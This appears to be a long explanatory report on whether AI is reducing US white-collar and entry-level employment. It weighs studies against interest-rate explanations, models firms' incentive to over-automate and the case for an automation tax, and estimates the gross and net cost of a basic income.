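A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). RAISE US aims to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

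The estimate depends heavily on the trend line. The report counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 4.5 percent fewer than the 33.4 million the trend predicts. If the natural growth rate since 2019 had been about two thirds of a percentage point a year lower than the trend assumes, there would be no shortfall. An aging population and lower immigration could explain some of that difference, and the report itself lists higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring as possible causes.

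It also reports, without relying on a trend line, that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found a similar split by industry. Employment in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI has fallen 1 percent since late 2022, and in computer systems design it has fallen 5 percent, while total employment has grown about 2.5 percent. Something is clearly holding back office work in particular, but the cause is disputed.

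### Did AI cause the decline?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Both factors could have reduced hiring in exposed occupations even without ChatGPT.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupation was claiming benefits. In occupations exposed to AI, that chance started to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI were the cause, the rise should have accelerated after the release. Exposure after ChatGPT seemed to have a large effect, but the effect disappeared when they accounted for interest rates.

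Unemployment insurance records miss many new graduates because they often can't claim benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Even before ChatGPT's release, the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the material that language models can handle found their first jobs faster, which suggests that AI had not made their skills worthless.

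However, higher interest rates don't easily explain why the effect differed by age. If expensive borrowing made firms want fewer programmers, they should have employed fewer experienced ones too, unless they cut back mainly by not hiring. Tucker found that industries exposed to AI aren't unusually sensitive to changes in interest rates, and that rates could explain at most a quarter of the fall in young people's employment, or about 3 of the 12 percentage points.

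Interest rates have also peaked, while AI has kept improving. Yet the gap in the payroll data grew from 15 to 19 percent in the year to June 2026, a period mostly after Frank and colleagues' data end. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the recent widening than of the first declines. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll study every month, makes a similar distinction. With the broadest set of controls, the declines in exposed jobs become statistically significant only in 2024, and the earlier ones probably had other causes.

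Jobs exposed to AI tend to employ college graduates, so anything that hurt graduates in general would look like an effect of AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference halved to 9 points. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. But if AI is the reason graduates are struggling, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

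A slow job market hurts people who need their first job more than people who already have one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes much of young graduates' trouble to a depressed hiring rate. Past recessions also suggest that young people in these occupations are vulnerable. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) examined how the industries now exposed to AI fared after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before ChatGPT. They measured how much worse young workers did in exposed industries than in other industries, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. Young workers' relative loss was about 15 percent after 2001, 18 percent after 2008 and 16 percent in the recent period.

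But the recent period had no comparable recession. In both earlier episodes, older workers' employment in exposed industries also fell. This time it seems to have risen slightly, and the young workers' loss is larger than in most periods without a downturn. So such a gap can appear without AI, but the earlier episodes don't explain why one appeared while the economy was growing.

Comparing employers that use AI with employers that don't is a more direct test, but the results so far conflict. Meng and Chen describe research in which US firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, and other research in which firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, hired more entry-level software engineers. These comparisons can also mislead, because firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, such as how fast they are growing.

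The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to government records of pay and employment. Frank and colleagues report that nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbot use was using chatbots, yet this had no measurable effect on earnings. Danish employers also reduced early-career employment, but the decline wasn't concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use. This pattern is probably the best single piece of evidence against blaming AI for young workers' difficulties, at least in Denmark. It doesn't rule out that employers everywhere are hiring cautiously because of what they expect AI to do soon.

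Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review of recent studies, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. The review seems right that the size of AI's effect is still uncertain. Ignoring the gap is harder to defend, because it appears in two independent sets of records and has kept growing in the one that extends to 2026.

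### How much the "no effect" findings rule out

Several studies of the whole workforce have found no clear effect of AI on jobs. The Budget Lab, a research group at Yale, asked whether Americans were moving out of the occupations that AI is best at. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which announced the results, reported that the labor market had been broadly stable for the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quoted the researchers as saying that this began before AI was widespread.

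In March 2026, Anthropic's economists also found no rise in unemployment since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But according to a summary on the website State of AI, they found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to start a job in those occupations. In July, the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that they "don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Anthropic has an interest in that finding because it sells AI, though its chief executive has been among the most outspoken in warning of job losses.

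A study can find no effect on jobs even when there is one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out*, asked how many jobs could have disappeared without these studies detecting the loss. They started from surveys in which American workers reported using generative AI for 4 to 6 percent of their working hours and saving about 2 percent of their hours by doing so. If 1,000 people each save 2 percent of their time, together they save as much time as 20 people work. If employers turned all of that saving into job cuts, 980 people would still have jobs, and an ordinary survey could easily miss the difference.

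Meng and Chen then redid the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations, using government survey data from early 2022 to early 2026. They estimated that employment grew about 1 percent more in the more exposed occupations, with a margin of error from 5 percent less to 8 percent more.

To judge whether a 5 percent loss is large, we can compare it with the time AI saves. The surveys imply that workers save about 36 minutes for every 100 minutes they spend using AI. If all the time saved became lost work, employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of working hours that involved AI. Meng and Chen's data are consistent with a fall of up to 0.39 percent, but also with no fall, so it's possible that all of the time saved became lost jobs or that none of it did.

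Whether the calculation rules out the worst case is a close call. One version did until Meng and Chen reran it with far more simulations. The method also assumes that AI use rises in step with exposure, and it relies on people's reports of their own use, so it can miss systems that answer customers without an employee. The Danish evidence may be more precise. By Meng and Chen's rough conversion, it does not rule out job losses equal to about a third of the time saved.

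Even the worst case in these calculations is small, because people still use AI for little of their work. If workers used AI for 30 percent of their hours and saved time at the same rate, turning all the savings into job cuts would eliminate about 11 percent of jobs, a loss that any careful study would detect. The studies do rule out a collapse of exposed occupations by early 2026.

### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

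Much of the public impression that AI is destroying jobs comes from employers. In October 2025, US companies announced more than 150,000 layoffs, the most for any October in over two decades, and attributed some of them to AI. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) cautioned that it was too soon to tell how much AI was to blame.

Executives have a reason to blame layoffs on AI, because they sound more competent saying that AI has made 1,000 jobs unnecessary than admitting that they hired 1,000 too many people in 2021. Critics call this "AI washing", which Frank and colleagues describe as blaming AI for cuts that companies make to save money, undo pandemic-era hiring or deal with poor results. Outsiders can rarely check these claims, because companies don't reveal how many people they would have laid off without AI.

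Layoff announcements also leave out new hires, so a firm that dismisses 500 support workers and hires 400 engineers makes news only for the dismissals. This overstates the net loss of jobs, but announcements may understate AI's effect by more. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the payroll records suggest, most of its effect never appears in announcements, because companies don't report the hires they decide not to make. Layoffs may still matter in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

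### What forecasters expect

Forecasters who study the whole economy expect unemployment to change little in 2027. Carbonaro collected three predictions for that year's average rate: 4.1 percent from the bank J.P. Morgan, 4.3 percent from a Philadelphia Fed survey of professional forecasters and 4.5 percent from the Congressional Budget Office. These forecasts rely on how the economy has behaved before, so they would probably be slow to reflect a break from past patterns.

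The consultancy McKinsey expects many workers to change jobs over the next decade, but no overall shortage of jobs. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to find a different kind of job. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labor. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only about one worker in seven could switch with little or no retraining. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid 40 percent of jobs, such as office support and retail, whereas most of the current alarm is about graduates.

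In September, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for 2030. They broke each US occupation into tasks and varied their assumptions about how fast AI improves, how independently it works and how quickly firms adopt it, according to *程序员转行电工* (Ge, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work on its own before 2030. In the "extreme" scenario, it outperforms people at most knowledge work and creates almost no new knowledge jobs. The output figures below are from *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), and the labor shares are from Ge. Total labor income is output multiplied by the labor share.

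| Scenario for 2030 | US output | Labor share | Labor income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.6 trillion | about 60% | $20.1 trillion |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion |

Workers as a group earn almost exactly the same in every row. In the extreme scenario, the economy produces nearly $11 trillion a year more than it would without AI, and essentially all of the increase goes to the owners of capital. Knowledge workers drop from 62.2 percent of the workforce to 48.7 percent. Some of them become electricians, nurses or builders, but 8.3 percent of the workforce, or about 14 million people at its present size, have not found new work by 2030.

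These scenarios describe what would follow from certain assumptions, so the extreme row is not Anthropic's prediction. According to Ge, the model leaves out robots, recessions, government responses and the demand created by building data centers. Robots seem the most serious omission, because displaced office workers move into physical jobs in the scenarios.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20 percent within five years. His warning, which SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, later weighed against the data, was much starker than his company's later research. The numbers seem to be his own judgment of where the technology was heading, not the output of an economic model. Unemployment of 20 percent would mean about 34 million people out of work, five times as many as in November 2026.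 His deadline is still more than three years away, and METR's tests show AI improving quickly, so the present rate of 4.0 percent doesn't prove him wrong. But for his warning to come true, the job market would have to worsen far faster than it has in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

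## Would a basic income or a profits tax slow the layoffs?

A basic income would help people after they lost their jobs. But Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argued in *The AI Layoff Trap*, first published in March 2026, that neither a basic income nor the profits tax that funds it would lead firms to lay off fewer people. In their model, competing firms automate more than is good for them, because each one ignores most of the spending that disappears when it lays someone off. Of the six remedies they examined, only a tax on automation fully corrects this.

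### How one firm's saving becomes the other firms' loss

Imagine ten identical firms that sell to the same customers. Each has 100 tasks and pays a worker $100 to do each one. AI could do any of them for $30. With *w* for the wage and *c* for the cost of the AI, the saving per task is

*s* = *w* − *c* = $100 − $30 = $70

The displaced worker gets 30 percent of the lost income back, from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend half their income on what these ten firms sell. With *λ* for the fraction they spend there and *η* for the fraction of lost income they recover, the firms' lost demand per task is

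*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

The firms split customers' spending equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only $3.50 in sales, and the other nine lose the remaining $31.50. Economists call this cost to the other firms an externality.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. In this example, switching the next task to AI costs $1 for every percent of tasks the firm has already switched. A firm that decides alone keeps going until this cost uses up its gain of $66.50 per task ($70 minus $3.50), which happens at 66.5 percent. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 percent. In general, with *N* firms and a friction *k* that measures how fast switching costs rise, the two automation rates are

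each firm's own choice = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

best for all firms together = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

Here *k* is $100, or 1 if the wage is set to 1. The table shows what one firm gains or loses compared with what it would earn if no firm automated.

| | Other nine automate 35% | Other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$613 | −$380 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +$1,109 | +$116 |

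Whatever the others do, a firm earns $496 more by automating 66.5 percent of its tasks than by stopping at 35 percent. All ten firms therefore automate 66.5 percent, and each gains $116 instead of the $613 it would have gained if all had stopped at 35 percent. An agreement to hold back wouldn't last, because every firm would profit from breaking it. Workers' income from each firm's 100 tasks, including what they recover, falls from $10,000 to $7,550 if the firms stop at 35 percent, and to $5,345 if they automate 66.5 percent.

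The problem gets worse with competition. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it would bear the whole loss, while two firms would go to 52.5 percent and a hundred to nearly 70 percent.

### What each policy does to the firm's decision

Suppose a UBI gives customers enough extra money to bring each firm another $500. Every figure in the table rises by $500, so a firm still earns $496 more by automating further. Everyone receives the same check whether or not they lose their job, so the check doesn't change how much a firm saves from a layoff or how much spending is lost because of it. The UBI could make matters slightly worse if the extra profit attracted new competitors. With 20 firms instead of ten, each would automate 68.25 percent.

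Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that the UBI comes out of general revenue. If the government instead funded it with a payroll tax that added $5 to the cost of each human task, the saving from automation would be $75 and firms would automate 71.5 percent. Funding a basic income this way would therefore increase layoffs.

A profits tax also leaves the decision unchanged, but for a different reason. If the government takes a quarter of profits, the extra $496 shrinks to $372, so the firm still earns more by automating. At a tax rate of *t*, the firm maximizes (1 − *t*) times its profit, and the choice that maximizes profit also maximizes that share of it. This holds only if firms can deduct the cost of automating as fully as they deduct wages.

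Insurance for displaced workers does change the calculation, because only people who lose work receive it. If it raised the share of income they recover from 30 to 60 percent, the lost demand per task would fall from $35 to $20, and the automation rate that is best for all the firms together would rise from 35 to 50 percent. But each firm would then lose only $2 of sales per task, so it would automate 68 percent of tasks, slightly more than before. The insurance narrows the gap between the two rates from 31.5 percentage points to 18 because it makes layoffs less harmful, but it doesn't slow them. Slowing them would require making the firm pay. If it owed $30 in severance for each task it automated, its saving per task would drop to $40 and it would automate only 38 percent.

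Sharing profits with workers does surprisingly little to slow automation. Even if the firms handed over all their profits, they would still automate 63.6 percent, because workers spend only half of that money in the sector and most of what they spend there goes to rival firms.

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm that an action does to others. In the example, the tax is $31.50 per automated task, or 0.315 of the wage, because automating a task costs the other nine firms that amount. After the tax, a firm saves $38.50 per task and still loses $3.50 of its own sales, so it stops automating at 35 percent of its tasks. If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, each firm ends up with its $613. If the government spends the revenue on successful retraining, displaced workers recover more of their income and the tax can come down over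 time.

A tax of half the right size would still eliminate three quarters of the firms' joint loss, because that loss grows with the square of the gap between the two rates.

### The reply from supporters of basic income

Scott Santens, who started the AI Pledge for Humanity, accepts that the trap exists but disputes the conclusion about UBI. In Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* (2026), he objected that the model treats a basic income as a constant, which is why it changes nobody's behavior in the model. He argued that a real basic income would let people retrain, start a business or wait for a good job, each of which would raise the share of lost income they recover. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede part of this, saying that their result does not cover every kind of UBI.

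If Santens is right about retraining, a UBI would work like the insurance above, making layoffs less damaging and very slightly more common. That suits him, because he wants machines to take over work as fast as they safely can. He thinks the harm comes from making people's income depend on having a job. On this view, a basic income's failure to slow automation is not a flaw.

The two sides are also closer on taxes than the paper's abstract suggests. Santens would use an automation tax to fund the payments, and the paper calls UBI a complement to the tax. By September, Santens was endorsing a Pigouvian tax that firms could avoid by giving workers a shorter week at full pay, cutting prices or paying the people they displace (*A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, 2026).

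In the model, sharing AI's profits does not by itself protect jobs. A government that relied on the plan would need to budget for the layoffs firms choose when nothing limits them.

### Does the spending really disappear?

The $100 that used to be a wage becomes income for others. The firm's owners get $70, less the cost of switching, and the AI company gets $30. Albrecht (2026) made this argument in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a month before the paper came out, against a popular scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis. He pointed out that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody, and that owners either spend their income or save it, which finances investment. His example was the hundreds of billions of dollars technology companies are spending on data centers.

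Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested the effect of owners spending some of their profits in the sector. If owners spent half their profits there, the firms in the example would automate 63.6 percent instead of 66.5, and the best joint rate would still be 35 percent. The paper also presents its single-sector model as cautious, because in a real economy layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But owners and AI companies spend money in other industries too. Adding more sectors makes the problem larger only if owners and AI companies spend less than the laid-off workers did and investment doesn't make up the difference.

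*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a whole economy in which workers spend everything they earn and the rich save much of their income. In the paper's example, AI raises the share of income going to capital from 40 to 43 percent and the economy's potential output by 10 percent. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, people buy less, firms have no reason to invest, and output settles about 7 percent lower than before. If it sets rates to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises by the full 10 percent. The same technology can therefore produce a slump or a boom, and the layoff model can't be used to predict which because it doesn't include a central bank.

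But central banks have limits. Keeping everyone employed while firms need fewer workers requires real wages to fall at first. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must tolerate the inflation. In a Bank of Canada paper, *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) likewise found that AI reduces the demand for labor in the short run and causes unemployment when wages can't fall. Later, weak spending may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily deliver.

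Fornaro and Wolf also recommend subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor. In the example, a subsidy of $31.50 for each task a person does gives a firm the same incentive as a tax of $31.50 on each task a machine does. But the subsidy costs the government money when it may also be trying to fund a basic income.

Spending on AI can also take money out of a region. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region whose law firms, accountants and design studios pay AI fees to a company elsewhere. Each firm can keep a team of specialists at a fixed cost or pay for AI as orders come in. If every firm keeps its team, local wages support enough business to pay for all the teams. If every firm automates, there is too little business for any one of them to rebuild its team alone. Both outcomes are stable, but all the firms earn more when they all keep their teams.

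The policy conclusion is less demanding than the one in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Automated firms would pay firms that keep their teams, at no cost to the public, and the payments would end once the teams were back. The assumption that money leaves the economy is also more believable here, at least for regions and countries that import their AI.

### What the customers gain

In the basic version of the layoff model, a firm produces as much with AI as with people, so when customers spend less, the firms sell the same goods at lower prices. The displaced worker buys less, everyone else gets more for their money, and customers as a group pay $35 less for the same goods. So the 35 percent rate that maximizes the firms' joint profit is the rate a cartel would choose, and customers often gain when competition lowers a cartel's profit. The paper says its results hold for a planner who also cares about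 workers' income, but it measures that income in dollars, without adjusting for prices.

The same problem affects its most striking claim, that better AI makes the trap worse. If AI also produces more per task than a person, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals. Because all firms do this, their market shares don't change. But customers end up with more goods, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates this benefit.

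More generally, a firm can lower other firms' revenue or other people's wages without making the economy less efficient. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, explains that such effects can cause real waste when they interact with other market failures, such as people's inability to insure against their skills losing value, but that this has to be shown separately. In his model, automation raises total consumption when productivity gains are large and many households own a share of them, and lowers it when ownership is concentrated and workers struggle to retrain. He roughly estimates that the United States is near the boundary between these two outcomes.

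A stronger reason to slow automation may be that it can waste the displaced person's time. Suppose the workers in the example recover 30 percent of their income by taking worse jobs. The economy then gains $30 of new work but uses $30 of AI to do the old job. After the cost of switching, the economy is worse off, even though the firm saved $70. This assumes that pay reflects what work is worth and that the person gets nothing from any extra free time.

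Earlier research supported a similar policy for related reasons. According to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022), economists at Dartmouth and MIT concluded that firms overlook how automation affects their workers. They recommended halving the pace of automation, with a tax on it while displaced workers retrain.

### If displaced workers find better jobs

Everything above assumes that displaced workers end up with less. If they moved to jobs that paid 20 percent more, each automated task would add $10 to the firms' sales. A firm would capture only $1 of that, so it would automate 71 percent of its tasks, when 80 percent would be best for all the firms. The right policy would then be to subsidize automation.

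The paper describes this case as unlikely, because people displaced in the past suffered large and lasting earnings losses. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the automation rates and the right tax are the same whether displaced workers struggle because too many people want the same jobs or because their skills have decayed.

Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”* (2026) described the trap as a "structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis", since detecting it would take more displacement than has happened so far. Falling profits during mass layoffs in an industry with many competitors, such as customer support, would be a sign of the trap, because cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits, at least at first.

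### What an automation tax would actually tax

The tax in the model falls on each task that passes from a person to a machine. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that authorities could estimate these shifts from payroll records, purchasing records and mandatory reports. But a firm that never hires a graduate has no layoff to report, and the payroll evidence suggests that AI has so far affected young workers through reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

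A tax on tokens would be easier to administer but less precise, because it would fall equally on AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that taxing only AI bought from outside suppliers could encourage firms to build their own, although the cost would deter most firms whose main business isn't AI.

The economist Raghuram Rajan supports a token tax that would start low and rise with experience, partly because US employers pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), he suggested pairing the tax with a credit for training. Firms could claim one third of the credit for each year that the trained worker stayed employed, with any employer. The tax is poorly targeted, and the credit would help correct this by rewarding firms whose workers stay employed.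 Rajan also warned against setting the tax so high that it impedes the use of AI, because AI can make production cheaper, which can increase sales and create jobs.

If only one country taxed automation, the tax could drive it abroad. A support firm could close its taxed office and buy the same service from a foreign company whose AI answers the calls. The workers would still lose their jobs, and the government would collect nothing.

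## How much would a basic income cost, and how much of a lost wage would it replace?

The US government collected $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The government therefore borrowed about $2 trillion even without paying for a basic income.

### Three sizes of payment

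The United States had about 267 million adults and 73 million children in 2024, which gives these gross costs for three possible payments:

| Yearly payment | Gross cost | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 per adult | $3.2 trillion | 59% |
| $16,000 per adult, $8,000 per child | $4.9 trillion | 90% |
| $53,000 per adult | $14.2 trillion | 262% |

The first row is Andrew Yang's $1,000 a month. The second is just above the official poverty line for a person living alone, which was $15,940 in 2024. The third comes from the journalist Eduardo Porter, who estimated the cost of paying every adult what the median American worker earns. In the Guardian article excerpted in Briefly's *Why universal basic income still can't meet the challenges*, he put the total at over $14 trillion, or about 45 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output.

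Median pay for full-time workers is higher than $53,000. It was $1,232 a week, or about $64,000 a year, in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). Paying every adult $64,000 a year would cost $17 trillion annually.

Other published totals are hard to compare because they cover different people or use old budgets. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in Semafor that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year. Paying all 340 million residents would cost $4.1 trillion, so his figure seems to exclude some of them. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* put the cost of a $10,000-a-year basic income at $3 trillion and called that about three quarters of the federal budget, but it is about two fifths of current federal spending.

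Even the smallest payment in the table would cost more than half of federal revenue, and it would leave some families poor. A couple with two children would get $24,000, because Yang's plan pays only adults. Porter pointed out that this is 25 percent below the poverty line for a family of that size.

### Why the net cost is much smaller

Supporters of basic income object that these totals include money people pay in tax and get straight back. Suppose a country of five adults pays each of them $12,000, funded by a flat 25 percent tax on earnings.

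| Earnings | Tax | Payment | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 | +$7,000 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | +$2,000 |
| $60,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 | −$3,000 |
| $120,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | −$18,000 |

The gross cost is $60,000, and the tax raises exactly that. Together, the two highest earners pay $21,000 more in tax than they receive, and the other three gain that amount. The net cost is $21,000, about a third of the gross cost. The break-even income, at which tax and payment are equal, is $12,000 divided by 0.25, or $48,000.

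Santens, in *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, cites Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach's estimate that the poverty-line payment would have a net cost of $605 billion to $649 billion a year. Calculating the cost household by household, instead of from averages for each income bracket, raises the figure to about $784 billion, which is 2.7 percent of GDP and less than a sixth of the gross cost. About 130 million people would gain overall. The proportions look similar in Britain, where *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom* (Widerquist and Arndt, 2023) estimated a net cost of about £45 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, for a roughly poverty-level payment.

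Santens is right that the gross cost overstates how much money changes hands. But the $784 billion is the cost left after a new 50 percent tax on other income, which each household pays until it has repaid its full basic income. The government would still have to raise that $784 billion.

The 50 percent tax would also be added to existing taxes. A couple with two children who earn $70,000 would owe it along with payroll tax of 7.65 percent and income tax of 12 percent, so they would keep about $300 of an extra $1,000 in earnings. A lower rate would let them keep more but raise the net cost, because the government would get less of each payment back.

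The net cost rises much faster than the payment. Raising the payment by half, to $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child, would raise the net cost to $1.93 trillion, about two and a half times as much. Existing net recipients would get more, and many more people would become net recipients because the break-even income for a single person would rise from $32,000 to $48,000. With a payment of $53,000 and the same tax rate, a single person would be a net recipient until they earned $106,000.

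### What happens to the net cost when jobs disappear

The net cost is low today because most adults have earnings that the government can tax. Suppose AI replaces the worker who earned $60,000 in the five-person country. If that income drops out of the tax base, the tax rate has to rise from 25 to 33 percent to fund the same payments, and the net cost rises from $21,000 to about $29,000. If the $60,000 goes instead to the firm's owner, who already earned $120,000, the rate can stay at 25 percent, but the net cost rises to $33,000, and the owner pays all of it.

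In 2016, 77 percent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income of 2,500 francs a month. The government had calculated that the payments would cost 208 billion francs a year, and that 128 billion of this could come from deducting up to 2,500 francs a month from each person's earnings. If AI had eliminated those earnings, most of the funding would have disappeared.

More limited displacement would add less to the cost. In the extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists published, about 14 million Americans have lost their jobs and not found new ones by 2030. If each of them lived alone and had earned enough to pay back the full $16,000, their job losses would add $224 billion to the $784 billion. The economy in that scenario produces nearly $11 trillion a year more than it would without AI. Even the gross cost of the poverty-line payment is less than half of that increase, though the $53,000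 payment would cost more than the entire increase.

Growth can therefore make a modest basic income much easier to afford, if governments can tax the gains. But the growth may not arrive in time. Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots* and supports a basic income, told Quartz that AI may be able to replace office workers before it is good enough to transform economic growth.

Santens also points out that, by the household-level calculation, the net cost of a poverty-line payment fell from 9.4 percent of GDP in 1967 to 2.7 percent in 2024. Much of this is because the US poverty line rises with prices but not with living standards. A payment of $16,000 in today's money was about two fifths of US output per person in 1967 and less than one fifth in 2024. The cost of a payment that rose with living standards would not have fallen so much as a share of GDP.

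A payment fixed in dollars would buy less as prices rose. At the latest inflation rate of 3.5 percent, $12,000 in ten years would buy only about as much as $8,500 buys now.

### The cost in poorer countries

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, compared the gross cost of a basic income across 130 countries in *Universal Basic Income proposals in light of ILO standards* (Ortiz, Behrendt and colleagues, 2018). The figures are now old. They are based on a payment set at each country's own poverty line, with the total expressed as a percentage of GDP.

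| Country income group | Full payment for everyone | Half payment for children |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.1% | 62.3% |
| Lower middle | 28.0% | 23.1% |
| Upper middle | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| High | 29.9% | 27.4% |

The cost of a basic income as a share of GDP is the average payment divided by output per person. If a country produces $600 per person and its poverty line is $480, paying everyone the poverty line costs 80 percent of GDP. The share is higher in rich countries than in middle-income ones because rich countries mostly define poverty relative to the median income, which sets a higher standard. The US does not define its poverty line this way, and the gross cost of the American payment above is only about 17 percent of GDP.

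Ortiz and colleagues also calculated that basic incomes in all low-income countries would cost a total of less than 0.7 percent of world output. The world could afford that, but rich countries would have to transfer more money to poor ones than any AI company's home government has proposed. A poor country whose call-center workers lose their jobs to a foreign AI system would need the payments but have few of the system's profits to tax.

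### Equal payments and unequal losses

How well a basic income replaces a wage depends on how large the wage was.

| Worker who loses a job | Old pay | Replaced by $12,000 | Replaced by $16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | $130,000 | 9% | 12% |
| Median full-time worker | $64,000 | 19% | 25% |
| Retail worker | $30,000 | 40% | 53% |

If the programmer has a $3,000 monthly mortgage, a basic income of $1,000 a month covers a third of it and leaves nothing for food. The programmer has probably lost health insurance too, since many Americans get it through their employer. A retail worker who loses their job is also in trouble, but could get by with a part-time job or a roommate. A retail worker who keeps their job and pays the 25 percent tax from the earlier example gains $4,500 a year.

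A pensioner with $24,000 a year from Social Security has no wage to lose. If the $12,000 comes on top of the pension and the tax applies to the pension too, the pensioner gains $6,000. If the payment replaces the pension, the pensioner loses half their income. Ortiz and colleagues warned against this. They thought a basic income might replace general welfare payments and unemployment benefits, but not pensions, other social insurance, or extra support for people with disabilities.

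A single parent of two who receives $14,000 in benefits would lose $2,000 if the government replaced those benefits with a basic income of $12,000 per adult. The poverty-line version, which also covers children, would pay the same family $32,000, a gain of $18,000. Whether a poor family gains can therefore depend more on which programs the government cuts than on the size of the headline payment.

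A basic income is paid to people whether or not they lost work to AI. The 14 million displaced people in Anthropic's extreme scenario are about 5 percent of adults, so they would receive about 5 percent of the money. Paying each of them the median full-time wage of $64,000 would cost about $900 billion a year, not much more than the $784 billion net cost of the poverty-line payment, which would give each of them $16,000.

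That alternative would do nothing for people who were already poor, and officials would have to decide whose job loss AI had caused. They would probably miss graduates who were never hired and workers who kept their jobs at lower pay. A basic income would reach both groups without requiring proof that AI was responsible, which is an advantage because the cause of a job loss has so far been hard to establish.

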